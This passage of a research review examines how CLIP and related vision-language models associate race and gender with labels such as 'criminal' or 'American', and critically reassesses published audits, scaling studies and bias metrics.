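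### Why another test gave the opposite result

In Sun and colleagues' test, "person" was the top match more often for Black faces than for White ones. Grammar may explain this and some of their results by age. Their template would turn a class called "Black" into "a photo of a Black", which few people would write. "A photo of a Latino" and "a photo of an Indian" are ordinary English, and "person" was the top match much less often for those two groups. Wolfe and Caliskan's captions all ended in "person", which made them equally grammatical.

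The versions of CLIP may also have differed, so this explanation needs a direct test. An easy one would be to run the same model on the same faces, with and without the word "person" after each race.

### Faces between two groups

*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) tested CLIP for hypodescent, also known as the one-drop rule, which is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the parent group with lower status. The practice helped to maintain slavery and segregation in the United States, and psychologists have found that Americans still tend to categorise mixed-race faces this way.

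Researchers took portraits from the Chicago Face Database and used an image generator to turn the face of a Black, Asian or Latino person into that of a White person of the same gender, in steps of 5%. They made 1,000 series for each combination of race and gender. At every step, they compared the picture with two captions, "a photo of a White person" and the same caption naming the other group. The table shows how often the other group's caption was the closer match.

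| Series | 75% minority face (%) | Even mix (%) | 25% minority face (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6 | 89.1 | 52.7 |
| Latina–White women | 92.2 | 75.8 | 50.3 |
| Black–White women | 97.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Black–White men | 96.5 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
| Asian–White men | 84.4 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Latino–White men | 77.4 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

CLIP favours the minority label for evenly mixed faces in all three women's series. Among the men's series, it does so only in the Black–White one, and only slightly. Human observers favour the minority label more strongly for men. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that CLIP is more sensitive to race in women's faces because captions describe women's looks more often.

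For CLIP, "a photo of a White person" seems to mean little more than "a photo of a person". Across each series of 21,000 pictures, the similarity to "White person" varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.010, compared with 0.013 to 0.028 for the other labels. It also rose and fell with the similarity to plain "person", with correlations between 0.60 and 0.82, whereas those for the Black, Asian and Latino labels were between 0.11 and 0.40.

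The tipping point is sensitive to wording. If the similarity to "Black person" fell evenly by 0.04 across a series while the similarity to "White person" stayed level, replacing "White" with a word that scored 0.004 higher throughout would move the tipping point by a tenth of the series. For Black–White men, a move of that size is enough to reverse the result, since the Black label won 67.5% of the time when the face was 55% Black and 42.5% when it was 45% Black. The result for Asian–White women is more robust, because the Asian label still won just over half the time when the face was three-quarters White.

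The generator is another source of doubt, because an even mix in its internal numbers may not look even to a person. However, Wolfe and colleagues had experts inspect several thousand of the pictures and judged them reliable enough for the purpose.

### What CLIP associates with "American"

In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) asked whether models treat White people as the typical Americans. They again used the Chicago Face Database, which shows volunteers who were all recruited in the United States. The table gives CLIP's association scores, which are positive when the words are closer to White faces.

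| Words compared with the faces | White vs. Asian | White vs. Black | White vs. Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We", "our", "familiar" and similar, rather than "they", "other" and similar | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| "someone who is patriotic" | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| "someone who is an immigrant to America" | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| "someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |

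CLIP associates Asian and Latino faces strongly with immigration and Black faces only weakly. It shows no difference between White and Black faces in their association with "we" and "they". These results resemble the findings of surveys of Americans, who tend to see Black people as native to the country and Asian people as foreign.

The last row may be partly an effect of wording. Wolfe and Caliskan read it as an association between fairness and people who are not White, which psychologists have also found in Americans. But the phrase contains the word "races", and if captions mention race mainly when the people pictured are not White, any phrase about race would be closer to the faces of people who are not White. A phrase that doesn't mention race, such as "someone who treats everyone fairly", would be a useful comparison.

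The study's best-known number comes from BLIP, which, unlike CLIP, writes answers to questions. BLIP's answer to "Is this person an American?" was yes for 96.7% of White people and 2.8% of Asian people. This result does not show how often CLIP would choose the class "American". The closest test of CLIP used it to steer an image generator from each portrait towards "an American person". Over the first 80 steps, skin became 35% brighter in the images of Black people and 15.7% brighter in those of White people. Since skin became brighter in both groups, a run with the phrase "a person" would help to show how much of the change comes from the word "American".

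### How well does CLIP recognise White faces?

If "White person" is a vague label for CLIP, zero-shot classification by race should be less accurate. OpenAI's FairFace test appears to confirm this, with 58.3% accuracy for White faces and 91.3% for all others. CLIP's image embeddings contain enough information to do better. When OpenAI trained a simple classifier on them with FairFace's own labels, it was right for 93.4% of White faces and 92.8% of the others. The 35-point drop for White faces in the zero-shot test must come from the text side, or from a difference between what "White" means in CLIP and what it meant to the annotators.

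What the two zero-shot figures mean depends on the classes, which OpenAI did not list for this test. A footnote contrasts CLIP with FairFace's own model, which it says had only the classes "White" and "Non-White". That implies that CLIP chose among finer groups, presumably FairFace's seven. (The footnote itself seems to be mistaken, since Kärkkäinen and Joo state that their published result for non-White faces used four groups: White, Black, Asian and Indian.)

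It is also unclear what counted as correct for a face that was not White, but OpenAI probably accepted any of the six non-White labels. Wolfe and colleagues assume that only the label for the right group counted, but CLIP would be unlikely to reach 91.3% across all six groups that way without any training on the task. Even Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier, which was trained on FairFace, matched human annotators' labels for only 24.7% of Latino faces and 37.6% of Southeast Asian faces, averaged over three other collections of photographs.

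If so, the scoring itself creates much of the gap. A model that picked one of seven labels at random would be right for 14% of White faces and 86% of the others. Nor did CLIP avoid the label "White". With seven groups of equal size, it would have given that label to

$$\frac{58.3+6\times 8.7}{7}\approx 15.8\%$$

of all faces, slightly more than the 14.3% who belong to the category. It just gave it to the wrong people nearly half the time. This fits the finding that similarity to "White person" barely changes with the face. It is poor evidence for hypodescent, which Wolfe and colleagues thought the figures might reflect, because a model following that rule would use the label "White" too rarely.

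Other tests give very different numbers. According to *VariFace* (2024), CLIP correctly classified 97.1% of the "Caucasian" faces in another collection, whose other categories are Asian, Indian and African. That collection uses "Caucasian" instead of "White" and has no Latino or Middle Eastern category, the two that human annotators most often confuse with White. *Multimodal Approaches to Fair Image Classification* (2024) reports an accuracy of 8.9% for White faces and 66.4% for Black faces with seven race classes, though its method adds generated pictures to CLIP's text labels. Separating the possible causes would require classifying the same faces several times, changing only "White" to "Caucasian" or "European", and publishing how often each group received each label.

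### A hypothesis about the crime labels

Markedness may also explain why White faces received crime labels more often than any other group in OpenAI's test for denigration. The ordinary classes in that test all named a race and a gender, with no plain "person" among them, while the crime classes named no race. For a White face, the ordinary label was a weak competitor, so a label such as "suspicious person" had less to beat. These invented similarities show how that could work:

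| Class | Photograph of a White man | Photograph of a Black man |
|---|---|---|
| The man's own race and gender | 0.235 | 0.270 |
| suspicious person | 0.240 | 0.245 |
| person (not in OpenAI's list) | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The Black man's picture is closer to "suspicious person", but only the White man's picture gets that label, and it would lose the label if "person" were added to the list of classes. In such a case, counting crime labels to measure association would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

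Nobody has shown that this happened, and the existing evidence is mixed. East Asian and Southeast Asian faces fit the hypothesis, because CLIP almost never preferred "person" for them and they had the lowest rates of crime labels. Sun and colleagues' results fit the more general idea that a weak ordinary label lets other words score highest. The order of the groups was the same for "fraudster" as for "person": Black, White, Indian, Latino. That would be unlikely if the order came mainly from the associations of "fraudster".

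Indian faces do not fit this pattern. They received crime labels almost as often as White faces, yet "person" scored higher than the race captions for fewer than 1.5% of them. "Indian" can also refer to Native Americans, which may weaken the label in some contexts, or CLIP may associate these faces with crime words. OpenAI's experiment also used a larger version of CLIP than Wolfe and Caliskan's.

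Repeating OpenAI's experiment could settle the matter. The repeat would keep the model, the 10,000 faces and the seven harmful classes, and change only the ordinary classes, first by adding "person" and then by replacing the 14 labels with "man" and "woman". The relevant measure is the difference between groups rather than the overall harm rate. If the hypothesis is right, White faces should lose far more of their crime labels than Black faces. Without using labels, researchers could also subtract each face's similarity to "person" from its similarity to "criminal". If the resulting score were no larger for White faces than for others, the weak race label would be the better explanation.

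### Templates, synonyms and adjectives

OpenAI found that accuracy improves when the template fits the task. "A photo of a {class}, a type of pet" helps with breeds of dogs and cats, and "a satellite photo of a {class}" helps with pictures taken from above. A template makes a difference only if it shifts some classes' similarity to a picture more than others'. This happens when it suits some class names better than others, as "a photo of a" suits "Latino" better than "Black".

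Longer descriptions have a similar effect. In *Multimodal Approaches to Fair Image Classification*, including gender in a race class raised accuracy for Black and Middle Eastern faces. The extra word gives the model another visible feature to match, but it can also make the caption less like what people write. Wolfe and Caliskan's age captions had awkward wording, such as "a photo of a person between 30 and 39 years old", which may partly explain why "person" so often scored higher for adults. Awkwardness cannot be the whole reason, because equally awkward captions scored higher than "person" for nearly all young children.

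The morphed faces provide some evidence that synonyms can score differently. Wolfe and colleagues added the labels "mixed race", "biracial" and "multiracial" for people of mixed ancestry. For faces in the middle of the Black–White men's series, "mixed race" had a higher average similarity than "Black" or "White", but "multiracial", which means much the same, scored lower than "White". Wolfe and colleagues suspect that web captions use the more colloquial term more often. The choice of label could therefore change whether a user concludes that CLIP can recognise mixed ancestry. Neither conclusion would be justified, because the similarity to all three labels was highest near the Black end of the series instead of in the middle.

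Adjectives are riskier than nouns because there is no correct way to assign them to a face. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) describes an earlier test by Dehouche, in which CLIP classified 10,000 computer-generated portraits. CLIP more often chose "attractive" for faces it classed as female or as White, and "rich" for faces it classed as male. Because CLIP assigned the gender and race as well as the adjective, the result shows that it associates these words with each other, which is not quite the same as a difference between groups of real people.

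Wolfe and colleagues found a similar pattern with 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "honest", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "filth" and "jail". In the Black–White series, the closer a face was to the label "Black", the closer it was to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. In the Asian–White series, the correlations were negative, at −0.43 for men and −0.22 for women. Replacing an insulting class with a milder evaluative word therefore may not remove the difference between groups.

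### Several descriptions in place of one

A user who does not trust any single wording can combine several. OpenAI put each ImageNet class into 80 templates, such as "a photo of a big {class}" and "a photo of a small {class}", and averaged the 80 text embeddings. This added 3.5 percentage points to the accuracy of the single template. For an image x and m descriptions with embeddings $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the similarity to their average $\bar y$ is

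$$\cos(x,\bar y)=\frac{1}{\lVert\bar y\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}x\cdot y_j$$

Summing over templates averages out the effects of their individual wording. If each template shifted the similarity by an independent random amount, averaging 80 of them would shrink the typical shift about ninefold. Averaging doesn't remove what the descriptions share, so if all 80 contain "criminal", the result keeps that word's associations with faces. The method therefore makes an audit's result less dependent on one template without making the model less biased.

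The factor in front of the sum can also distort the result. The length $\lVert\bar y\rVert$ is 1 if all the descriptions have the same embedding, and it shrinks as they differ more. Suppose two classes both have an average similarity of 0.24 to a picture, but have lengths of 0.95 and 0.92. Their final similarities are 0.253 and 0.261, which makes the class with the more varied descriptions over twice as probable. A user who writes ten different descriptions for one group and ten near-copies for another could accidentally favour the first group's label. Using the same templates for every class reduces this risk.

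### The same classes in ten languages

Translating a class also rewords it. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, audited three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. Each version has a text encoder that handles many languages. M-CLIP's developers trained its encoder to give translated captions the same embeddings as CLIP gives the English originals. If this worked perfectly, the language of a class would make no difference.

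The audit reports some of the same numbers as different biases in its text and tables. For example, NLLB-CLIP's English score of 2.58 is described as a gender gap in crime labels in the text, a gender gap in words about agency in the summary table, and a race gap in crime labels in the table of results by language. The figures below all come from the row of the table by language for the gender gap in crime labels on FairFace, where the English values agree with the summary table. They are Max Skew values, where 0 means equal treatment.

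| Language | NLLB-CLIP | CAPIVARA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| French | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Portuguese | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Slovenian | 2.12 | 0.31 |
| Hindi | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Xhosa | 0.02 | 1.22 |
| Turkish | 0.11 | 1.08 |
| Farsi | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The gap between men and women changes greatly with the language, even though the pictures and the image encoder stay the same. The languages rank differently in the two models, and Xhosa has the smallest gap in one and the largest in the other. Max Skew is unstable when a label is rare, so single values such as 2.12 deserve little weight.

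These figures do not support the conclusions of Al Sahili and colleagues that multilingual models have a stronger gender bias than English-only ones and that grammatical gender amplifies it. NLLB-CLIP's gap in English is smaller than the gaps of the three English-only models in the audit, which range from 0.23 to 1.19. CAPIVARA-CLIP's average gap is 0.44 for Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, which have no grammatical gender. Its average for Spanish, French and Slovenian, which have it, is similar, at 0.51. NLLB-CLIP's averages differ more, at 0.32 and 0.83, but only because of one high value, for Slovenian.

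Some of the variation may come from the translations. Al Sahili and colleagues translated the prompts with an OpenAI language model and checked only a few of the translations. The Turkish prompt for "unfriendly", for example, uses *soğuk*, which literally means "cold". Translation can also add grammatical gender that the English lacks. The Spanish for "a dishonest person" is *una persona deshonesta*, which is feminine even when the person is a man. If a model associates feminine endings with pictures of women, this class will fit women's faces better than the English phrase does. *Un individuo deshonesto* has almost the same meaning but is masculine, so comparing the two Spanish phrases on the same faces would measure the effect.

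## Do larger models and larger datasets reduce the bias?

Neither a larger model nor a larger dataset reliably reduces social bias. When researchers at Google DeepMind increased the training data from 1 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs, their models still matched about 85% of random pictures with "male" rather than "female". In other studies, bias rose with scale in some models and fell in others, and the direction often depended on the labels or photographs in the test.

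### What more data can change

The contrastive loss gives a reason to expect that larger models and datasets won't reduce the bias, because it trains the model to match the patterns in its captions. If women appear in 80% of the web's pictures captioned "nurse", the share in a dataset with 100 such captions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for 10,000 captions. The larger dataset therefore brings the model closer to 80%, not 50%. A larger network can fit its data more closely, which should have a similar effect.

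A 2024 study of 43 CLIP models by Wolfe and others, as summarised by Girrbach and colleagues, found that models trained on more data reproduced human biases more closely. The study compared the traits that the models and people associated with faces, including traits that no photograph can show, such as trustworthiness.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of dataset size in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs, drew random samples of 1% and 10%, and trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each of the three datasets. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so those with smaller datasets trained on the same pairs repeatedly. The table gives the percentage of random ImageNet pictures that each model matched with "male" rather than "female".

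| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 83.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Middle | 88.2 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| Largest | 86.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |

Bias does not consistently rise or fall with the amount of data or the size of the model. Since ImageNet's pictures mostly show animals and objects, the test measures which gender the model treats as the default, not how it labels people. Wang and colleagues also tested the largest model on FairFace with five pairs of occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs did not weaken the association between gender and occupation.

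They did find smaller gaps in accuracy between pictures of objects from different regions of the world. For the middle-sized model, the gap fell from 4.0 to 2.8 when the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs. They also report an improvement by household income, but that gap fell by only 0.9 in two models and rose by 0.6 in the third. More data may help a model recognise unfamiliar stoves and houses without changing what it associates with women and men.

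### Why "criminal" became more common in one model

The best-known evidence that scale makes bias worse comes from *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), by Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues. They used the 597 portraits with neutral expressions in the Chicago Face Database. The classes were OpenAI's seven harmful classes and one harmless class, "human being".

Of the 14 OpenCLIP models tested, only three architectures had one version trained on LAION-400M and another on LAION-2B. In their names, B stands for "base" and L for "large", and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the encoder divides an image into. B/32 and B/16 each have about 150 million parameters, and L/14 has 428 million. The table shows the percentage of men that each version labelled "criminal".

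| Architecture | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 99.5 → 79.6 | 98.1 → 51.0 | 89.2 → 33.3 | 88.9 → 9.6 |
| B/16 | 89.0 → 49.5 | 84.1 → 38.5 | 62.6 → 26.9 | 41.8 → 9.6 |
| L/14 | 12.4 → 77.4 | 1.9 → 71.2 | 8.1 → 61.3 | 0.0 → 28.8 |

Birhane and colleagues summarise the result for L/14 as increases of 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. These figures are percentage points, and the rate for Black men became six times as high. They also report falls of 20% and 47% for "smaller models", but these are percentage points too, and come from B/32 alone. B/16 had falls of 40 and 46 points.

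When trained on the larger dataset, B/32 and L/14 label Black men "criminal" about equally often. They differ mainly when trained on the smaller dataset, because L/14 then uses another insult, "suspicious person", more often than "criminal". The next table shows how L/14's labels changed between the two datasets, in percentage points.

| Group | "human being" | "criminal" | "suspicious person" |
|---|---|---|---|
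| Black men | +1 | +63 | −65 |
| Latino men | +6 | +69 | −75 |
| White men | −2 | +54 | −52 |
| Asian men | +50 | +29 | −79 |
| Black women | −15 | +20 | −5 |
| Latina women | −41 | +36 | +5 |
| White women | −56 | +21 | +34 |
| Asian women | +11 | +7 | −18 |

(The change for Black men is 63 points here and 65 in the previous table, probably because the two sets of figures average over different versions of the model.)

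"Human being" was the only harmless class, so the total share of harmful labels rises by as much as the "human being" share falls. For Black and Latino men, the total hardly changed, and "criminal" mostly replaced "suspicious person". "Criminal" may be the worse label, but this change is much smaller than it appears from the headline figures. If the two labels fit a group's portraits almost equally well, a small shift in the embeddings can move most of those portraits from one label to the other. The total rose most for White and Latina women, whom the summary does not mention, and fell by about 50 percentage points for Asian men.

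Birhane and colleagues describe the results for non-human labels inconsistently. They write that the scores for "animal" and the three apes were close to zero, but also that the models chose these labels instead of "human being". In the abstract, they write that such labels became less likely with more data. Their figures support the first description. The largest change for any group was a fall of 1.8 percentage points, or about one portrait. The test therefore provides almost no evidence on whether scale affects how often models label people as animals, an error that was frequent for Black faces in OpenAI's original test.

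The gap between groups moved in the opposite direction to the rate of "criminal" labels. Max Skew between Black and White men, calculated from the first table of "criminal" labels, rose from 0.11 to 1.39 in B/32 and from 0.42 to 0.84 in B/16, while both groups received the label less often. In L/14, Max Skew fell from 0.53 to 0.26, while both groups received the label far more often. The experiment can therefore support opposite conclusions about scale, depending on the measure.

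The models differed in more than the amount of data. LAION's makers had lowered the minimum CLIP similarity for including a pair from 0.30 to 0.28. Judging by the names of the released versions, the models trained on LAION-2B also processed 32 to 34 billion examples during training, compared with about 13 billion for the others. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that training settings probably influenced the results, and that another choice of labels, template or default class could reverse them. One such choice is "a photo of a human being", an unusual caption for a portrait.

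### Model size, dataset size and data source

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Size ≠ Fairness*, tried to separate three factors by comparing OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, using two encoder sizes and, for OpenCLIP, two dataset sizes. The captions in their crime test also named the group, as in "photo of a Black man criminal". The table gives Max Skew for crime labels (FairFace first, then PATA) and the percentage of all portraits that received such a label.

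| Model and training pairs | Gender skew | Race skew | Crime labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, 400 million | 1.19 / 1.09 | 1.81 / 3.59 | 8 / 3 |
| CLIP L/14, 400 million | 0.23 / 0.20 | 5.28 / 1.54 | 13 / 5 |
| OpenCLIP B/32, 400 million | 0.45 / 1.86 | 1.64 / 0.69 | 6 / 8 |
| OpenCLIP L/14, 400 million | 2.18 / 3.10 | 2.76 / 2.18 | 3 / 8 |
| OpenCLIP B/32, 2 billion | 1.07 / 1.98 | 1.30 / 1.34 | 5 / 7 |
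| OpenCLIP L/14, 2 billion | 2.65 / 1.24 | 4.02 / 4.64 | 3 / 7 |

Al Sahili and colleagues contradict themselves about how the data source affects bias. In the abstract, they attribute more gender bias to CLIP's data and more racial bias to LAION's, but in the introduction they write the reverse. Their table mostly supports the introduction. At 400 million pairs, OpenCLIP has higher gender skew and CLIP has higher race skew, in three of four comparisons each. But the direction can change with the evaluation dataset. For L/14, CLIP's race skew is nearly double OpenCLIP's on FairFace (5.28 vs. 2.76) but lower on PATA (1.54 vs. 2.18).

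The larger encoder reduced gender skew in CLIP on both sets of pictures, but increased it in OpenCLIP in three of four comparisons across the two training datasets. Race skew rose with encoder size in five of six comparisons, the exception being CLIP on PATA. Increasing LAION from 400 million to 2 billion pairs raised gender skew and race skew in three of four comparisons each, while crime labels became slightly rarer or stayed equally common.

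These skews are unstable because the labels are rare. Suppose 100 people in one group and 10 in another group of the same size receive a crime label, which gives a skew of 9. If five of the ten lose the label, the skew becomes 19. Several values in the table could therefore change a lot with a slightly different selection of faces.

The results for stereotypes differ from those for crime. When both OpenCLIP encoders were trained on 400 million image-text pairs, the larger one gave 35% of FairFace portraits a label for low agency, such as a lack of competence or drive, compared with 2% for the smaller one. Increasing the data to 2 billion pairs raised labels for low communion, such as unfriendliness, from 16% to 42% in the smaller encoder, but lowered them from 20% to 17% in the larger one. Gender skew for communion fell in both encoders. These decreases contradict Al Sahili and colleagues'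 statement that every measure became worse with more data.

They also compared OpenCLIP L/14 trained on 400 million pairs and on 2 billion, as Birhane and colleagues did, but the share of crime labels stayed at 3% on FairFace and fell from 8% to 7% on PATA. The steep increase in "criminal" labels that Birhane and colleagues found evidently depends on the portraits and class set.

### A study of 194 models

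*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Only one of its two bias tests concerns people. In that test, the models decide whether a person in a celebrity photograph from the CelebA dataset has blonde hair. A model that associates blonde hair with women may fail on blonde men. In the other test, UrbanCars, the models decide whether a car is an urban or a country type when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, may be misleading.

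Both tests use worst-group accuracy, the share of correct answers in the group where the model does worst. The table shows how closely the ranking of models by size matches their ranking by accuracy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Factor | ImageNet accuracy | Hair colour, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
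| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often also have better training data, so the correlation of 0.48 may not mean that size itself reduces bias about people. Sarridis and colleagues therefore made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the network changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, but worse on hair colour in 16, with an average loss of 0.56 percentage points. For cars, the average loss was 4.22 points.

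Worst-group accuracy also mixes bias with general ability. A model that is right half the time for every group has no disparity but scores only 50%, so a more capable model can score higher without relying less on gender.

The claim that careful selection of training data improves the result by up to 25 points is based on the results for cars. Models trained on the selected dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The advantage almost disappears for people. On hair colour, models trained on the same two datasets scored 78.0% and 77.7%.

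### SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2

Developers can reduce one kind of bias without making the model larger. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (*SigLIP 2*, 2025) tested how often a model matches random objects with "men" rather than "women", and scored the distance from an even split. The original SigLIP scored 35.5%, meaning it chose "men" 85.5% of the time. SigLIP 2, at the same size and resolution, scored 7.3%.

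For SigLIP 2, Google DeepMind filtered the training data to balance the genders and weaken links between gender and occupation. It also changed the training tasks and the mix of languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. But filtering is the most likely cause of the lower bias, since a hundredfold increase in unbalanced data had left the preference for "male" at about 85%. Tschannen and colleagues also found less of this bias in larger models, but the three sizes that Wang and colleagues tested don't show this trend. Differences in accuracy by income and region barely shrank. Tschannen and colleagues reported no other fairness measures, so their results don't show whether SigLIP 2 has weaker occupational stereotypes or gives fewer demeaning labels.

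On the hair-colour test of Sarridis and colleagues, SigLIP 2 models did no better than the original SigLIP models, averaging 86.4% for the worst group compared with 87.0%. Even among recent models, the effect of size differs between families. The larger SigLIP 2 models did slightly worse than the smallest. In MetaCLIP 2, Meta's successor to MetaCLIP, the larger model did better, with 86.1% against 83.0% at the lower resolution and 86.0% against 84.4% at the higher one.

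### Which claims about scale hold?

The claim with the broadest support is that developers cannot rely on scale to remove bias, which holds for gender defaults, occupational associations and hair colour, and across CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. The evidence that the choice of data matters more than the size of the network is also fairly strong, because both the controlled comparisons and the regression by Ghate and colleagues on 131 models support it. This evidence does not identify which property of a dataset matters.

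The evidence gives much less support to a general rule that scale increases bias. The rise in "criminal" labels occurred in one of three architectures and did not recur with other portraits and captions. Race skew increases more consistently with encoder size, but this result comes from six models and an unstable measure. CLIP and OpenCLIP rank differently by race skew depending on the set of photographs.

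The evidence also doesn't support a general rule that scale reduces bias. Ghate and colleagues cite Berg and others (2022), who compared nine CLIP models and found less gender bias in those trained on more data. Nine models are too few to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its source, and Wang and colleagues found no such improvement when they held the source constant.

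## Do bias measurements agree, and do they predict behaviour in use?

Different measurements of bias often rank models and groups differently, because they measure different things and are affected by features of the pictures other than race and gender. Bias in CLIP's embeddings predicts bias in image search, which uses those embeddings directly. But for systems that add a language model to CLIP's image encoder, the one study to compare many encoders found no reliable link between bias in the encoder and bias in the finished system.

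### What each kind of probe can show

A test that makes the model choose among labels, such as the FairFace test by Agarwal and colleagues, comes close to what the user of a classifier would see, but the result depends on which labels are offered. An association score avoids that dependence but can detect a tendency that never changes which label the model chooses. In a retrieval test, the researcher ranks a collection of pictures by their similarity to a query that names no group, such as "a photo of a doctor", and counts how many people from each group appear in the first k results. This resembles image search, but the pictures compete with each other, so the result depends on the collection and on k.

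The usual measure for retrieval is also called MaxSkew, but it is a different formula from the Max Skew used for labels:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_{g}\ \ln\frac{f_g}{e_g}$$

Here $f_g$ is group g's share of the first k results and $e_g$ is its share of the whole collection. If 50% of the collection and 75% of the results show women, the value is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With two groups of equal size, the value can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas Max Skew for labels has no upper limit.

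Association scores compare groups' average similarity to a query, so they can understate or miss differences among the top-ranked images, which retrieval tests measure. Suppose a collection of 86,744 faces, the size of FairFace's training set, is half women and half men, and each group's similarities to a query follow a bell curve. If the curves are equally wide and the women's average is half a standard deviation higher, women make up about 60% of the top half of the ranking but about 85% of the first 100 results. If the averages are equal but the women's similarities are spread 20% more widely, the association score is zero, yet women still make up almost 90% of the first 100 results.

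*Multimodal Bias* (Mandal, Little and Leavy, 2023) combines two probes of CLIP. The researchers collected 1,260 pictures by searching Google for "man" and "woman" in the languages of nine world regions, and had CLIP label them with adjectives and occupations. For the pictures from Arabic searches, the most frequent adjective was "knowledgeable" for men and "modest" for women. The researchers then measured how close CLIP's text encoder places the chosen labels to words such as "he" and "she". This score shows whether the labels fit the text encoder's own gender associations, not whether they demean anyone. For example, CLIP labelled 12 of the men "cowardly", but that label affects the score only if its embedding is closer to words for one gender.

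### Searching with 374 words

Most audits of CLIP use a few dozen loaded words. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 374, sorted into ten types, including crime, health, religion, politics and occupation. The researchers took words from earlier studies and added about 40% of those suggested by the language model GPT-3.5. They adapted the template to each word's grammar, placing adjectives before "person" and leaving nouns on their own. For each word, they retrieved the 100 closest faces in FairFace's training set and calculated an association score that compares one group with everyone else.

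When an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B retrieved faces for "homemaker", more than half were of Indian women, who make up about 7% of the faces searched. The results for "farmer" were mainly Indian men, and those for "CEO" were mainly White men. A test of gender alone would have shown that the model associates "homemaker" with women, but not that the women retrieved were mostly Indian.

The table shows the word from two of the lists that the model associates most strongly with each group.

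| Group | Crime and justice | Score | Politics | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | psychopath | 0.32 | globalist | 0.76 |
| Black | felon | 0.37 | populist | −0.07 |
| Latino | gang-related | 0.20 | socialist | 0.36 |
| Middle Eastern | terrorist | 1.05 | terrorist | 1.11 |
| East Asian | abnormal | 0.40 | authoritarian | 0.31 |

"Terrorist" stands out, with a difference of more than one standard deviation between Middle Eastern faces and all others. Several of the other words are weak evidence of bias, because a table like this gives every group a top word even when the model associates none of the words with it. "Populist", for example, is slightly further from Black faces than from the rest. The two scores for "terrorist" differ, perhaps because the two lists used different templates.

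To compare whole models, Hamidieh and colleagues calculated the normalised entropy of the groups' shares $p_g$ among the 100 results, where n is the number of groups:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{g}p_g\ln p_g$$

A value of 1 means that all groups appear equally often, and 0 means that all the results show one group. Moderate imbalance lowers the value only a little. For example, 75 men and 25 women give 0.81. Gender bias was strongest for occupations, and racial bias was strongest for religion, politics and education. The OpenCLIP model had the most gender bias of the four models tested and the least racial bias, so its rank depends on the attribute measured. A version of CLIP that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias had the least gender bias but the most racial bias. Its encoder differs in size from that of the OpenAI model in the comparison, so the adjustment may not be the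 only cause.

Hamidieh and colleagues argue that because each picture contains only a face, the model's bias must explain any association. But photographs of faces also vary in expression, angle and lighting, which may differ on average between groups.

### Changing one facial feature at a time

To separate these influences, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues used computer-generated faces in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*. An earlier team had started from 100 random faces and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and three races (Asian, Black and White). It then made 29 altered copies of each version, with nine changes in age, nine in smiling, seven in lighting and four in pose. Including the unaltered image, each version has 30 pictures, for a total of 100 × 6 × 30 = 18,000. Human raters checked that each change had worked and had not altered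 the face's apparent identity.

Hausladen and colleagues compared pictures of faces with words that psychologists use for social judgements, such as those for warmth and competence. They subtracted each face's similarity to a neutral text, such as "a photo of a person", from its similarity to each word, because the neutral text fitted Asian women best and Black men worst. They then measured how much the result changed within pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute.

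Replacing one face with another of the same race and gender caused the largest changes. Smiling had a larger effect than age, and the effect of lighting did not differ significantly from that of age. This ranking depends partly on how much each attribute changes. The researchers required a minimum difference in smiling and in age, but the sizes of these differences can't be compared directly because they have no common unit.

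The effect of facial expression also depended on race and gender. Of the six groups, Black women had the lowest similarity to words for competence when frowning most and the highest when smiling most. An audit with one photograph per person could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Black women depending on their expressions.

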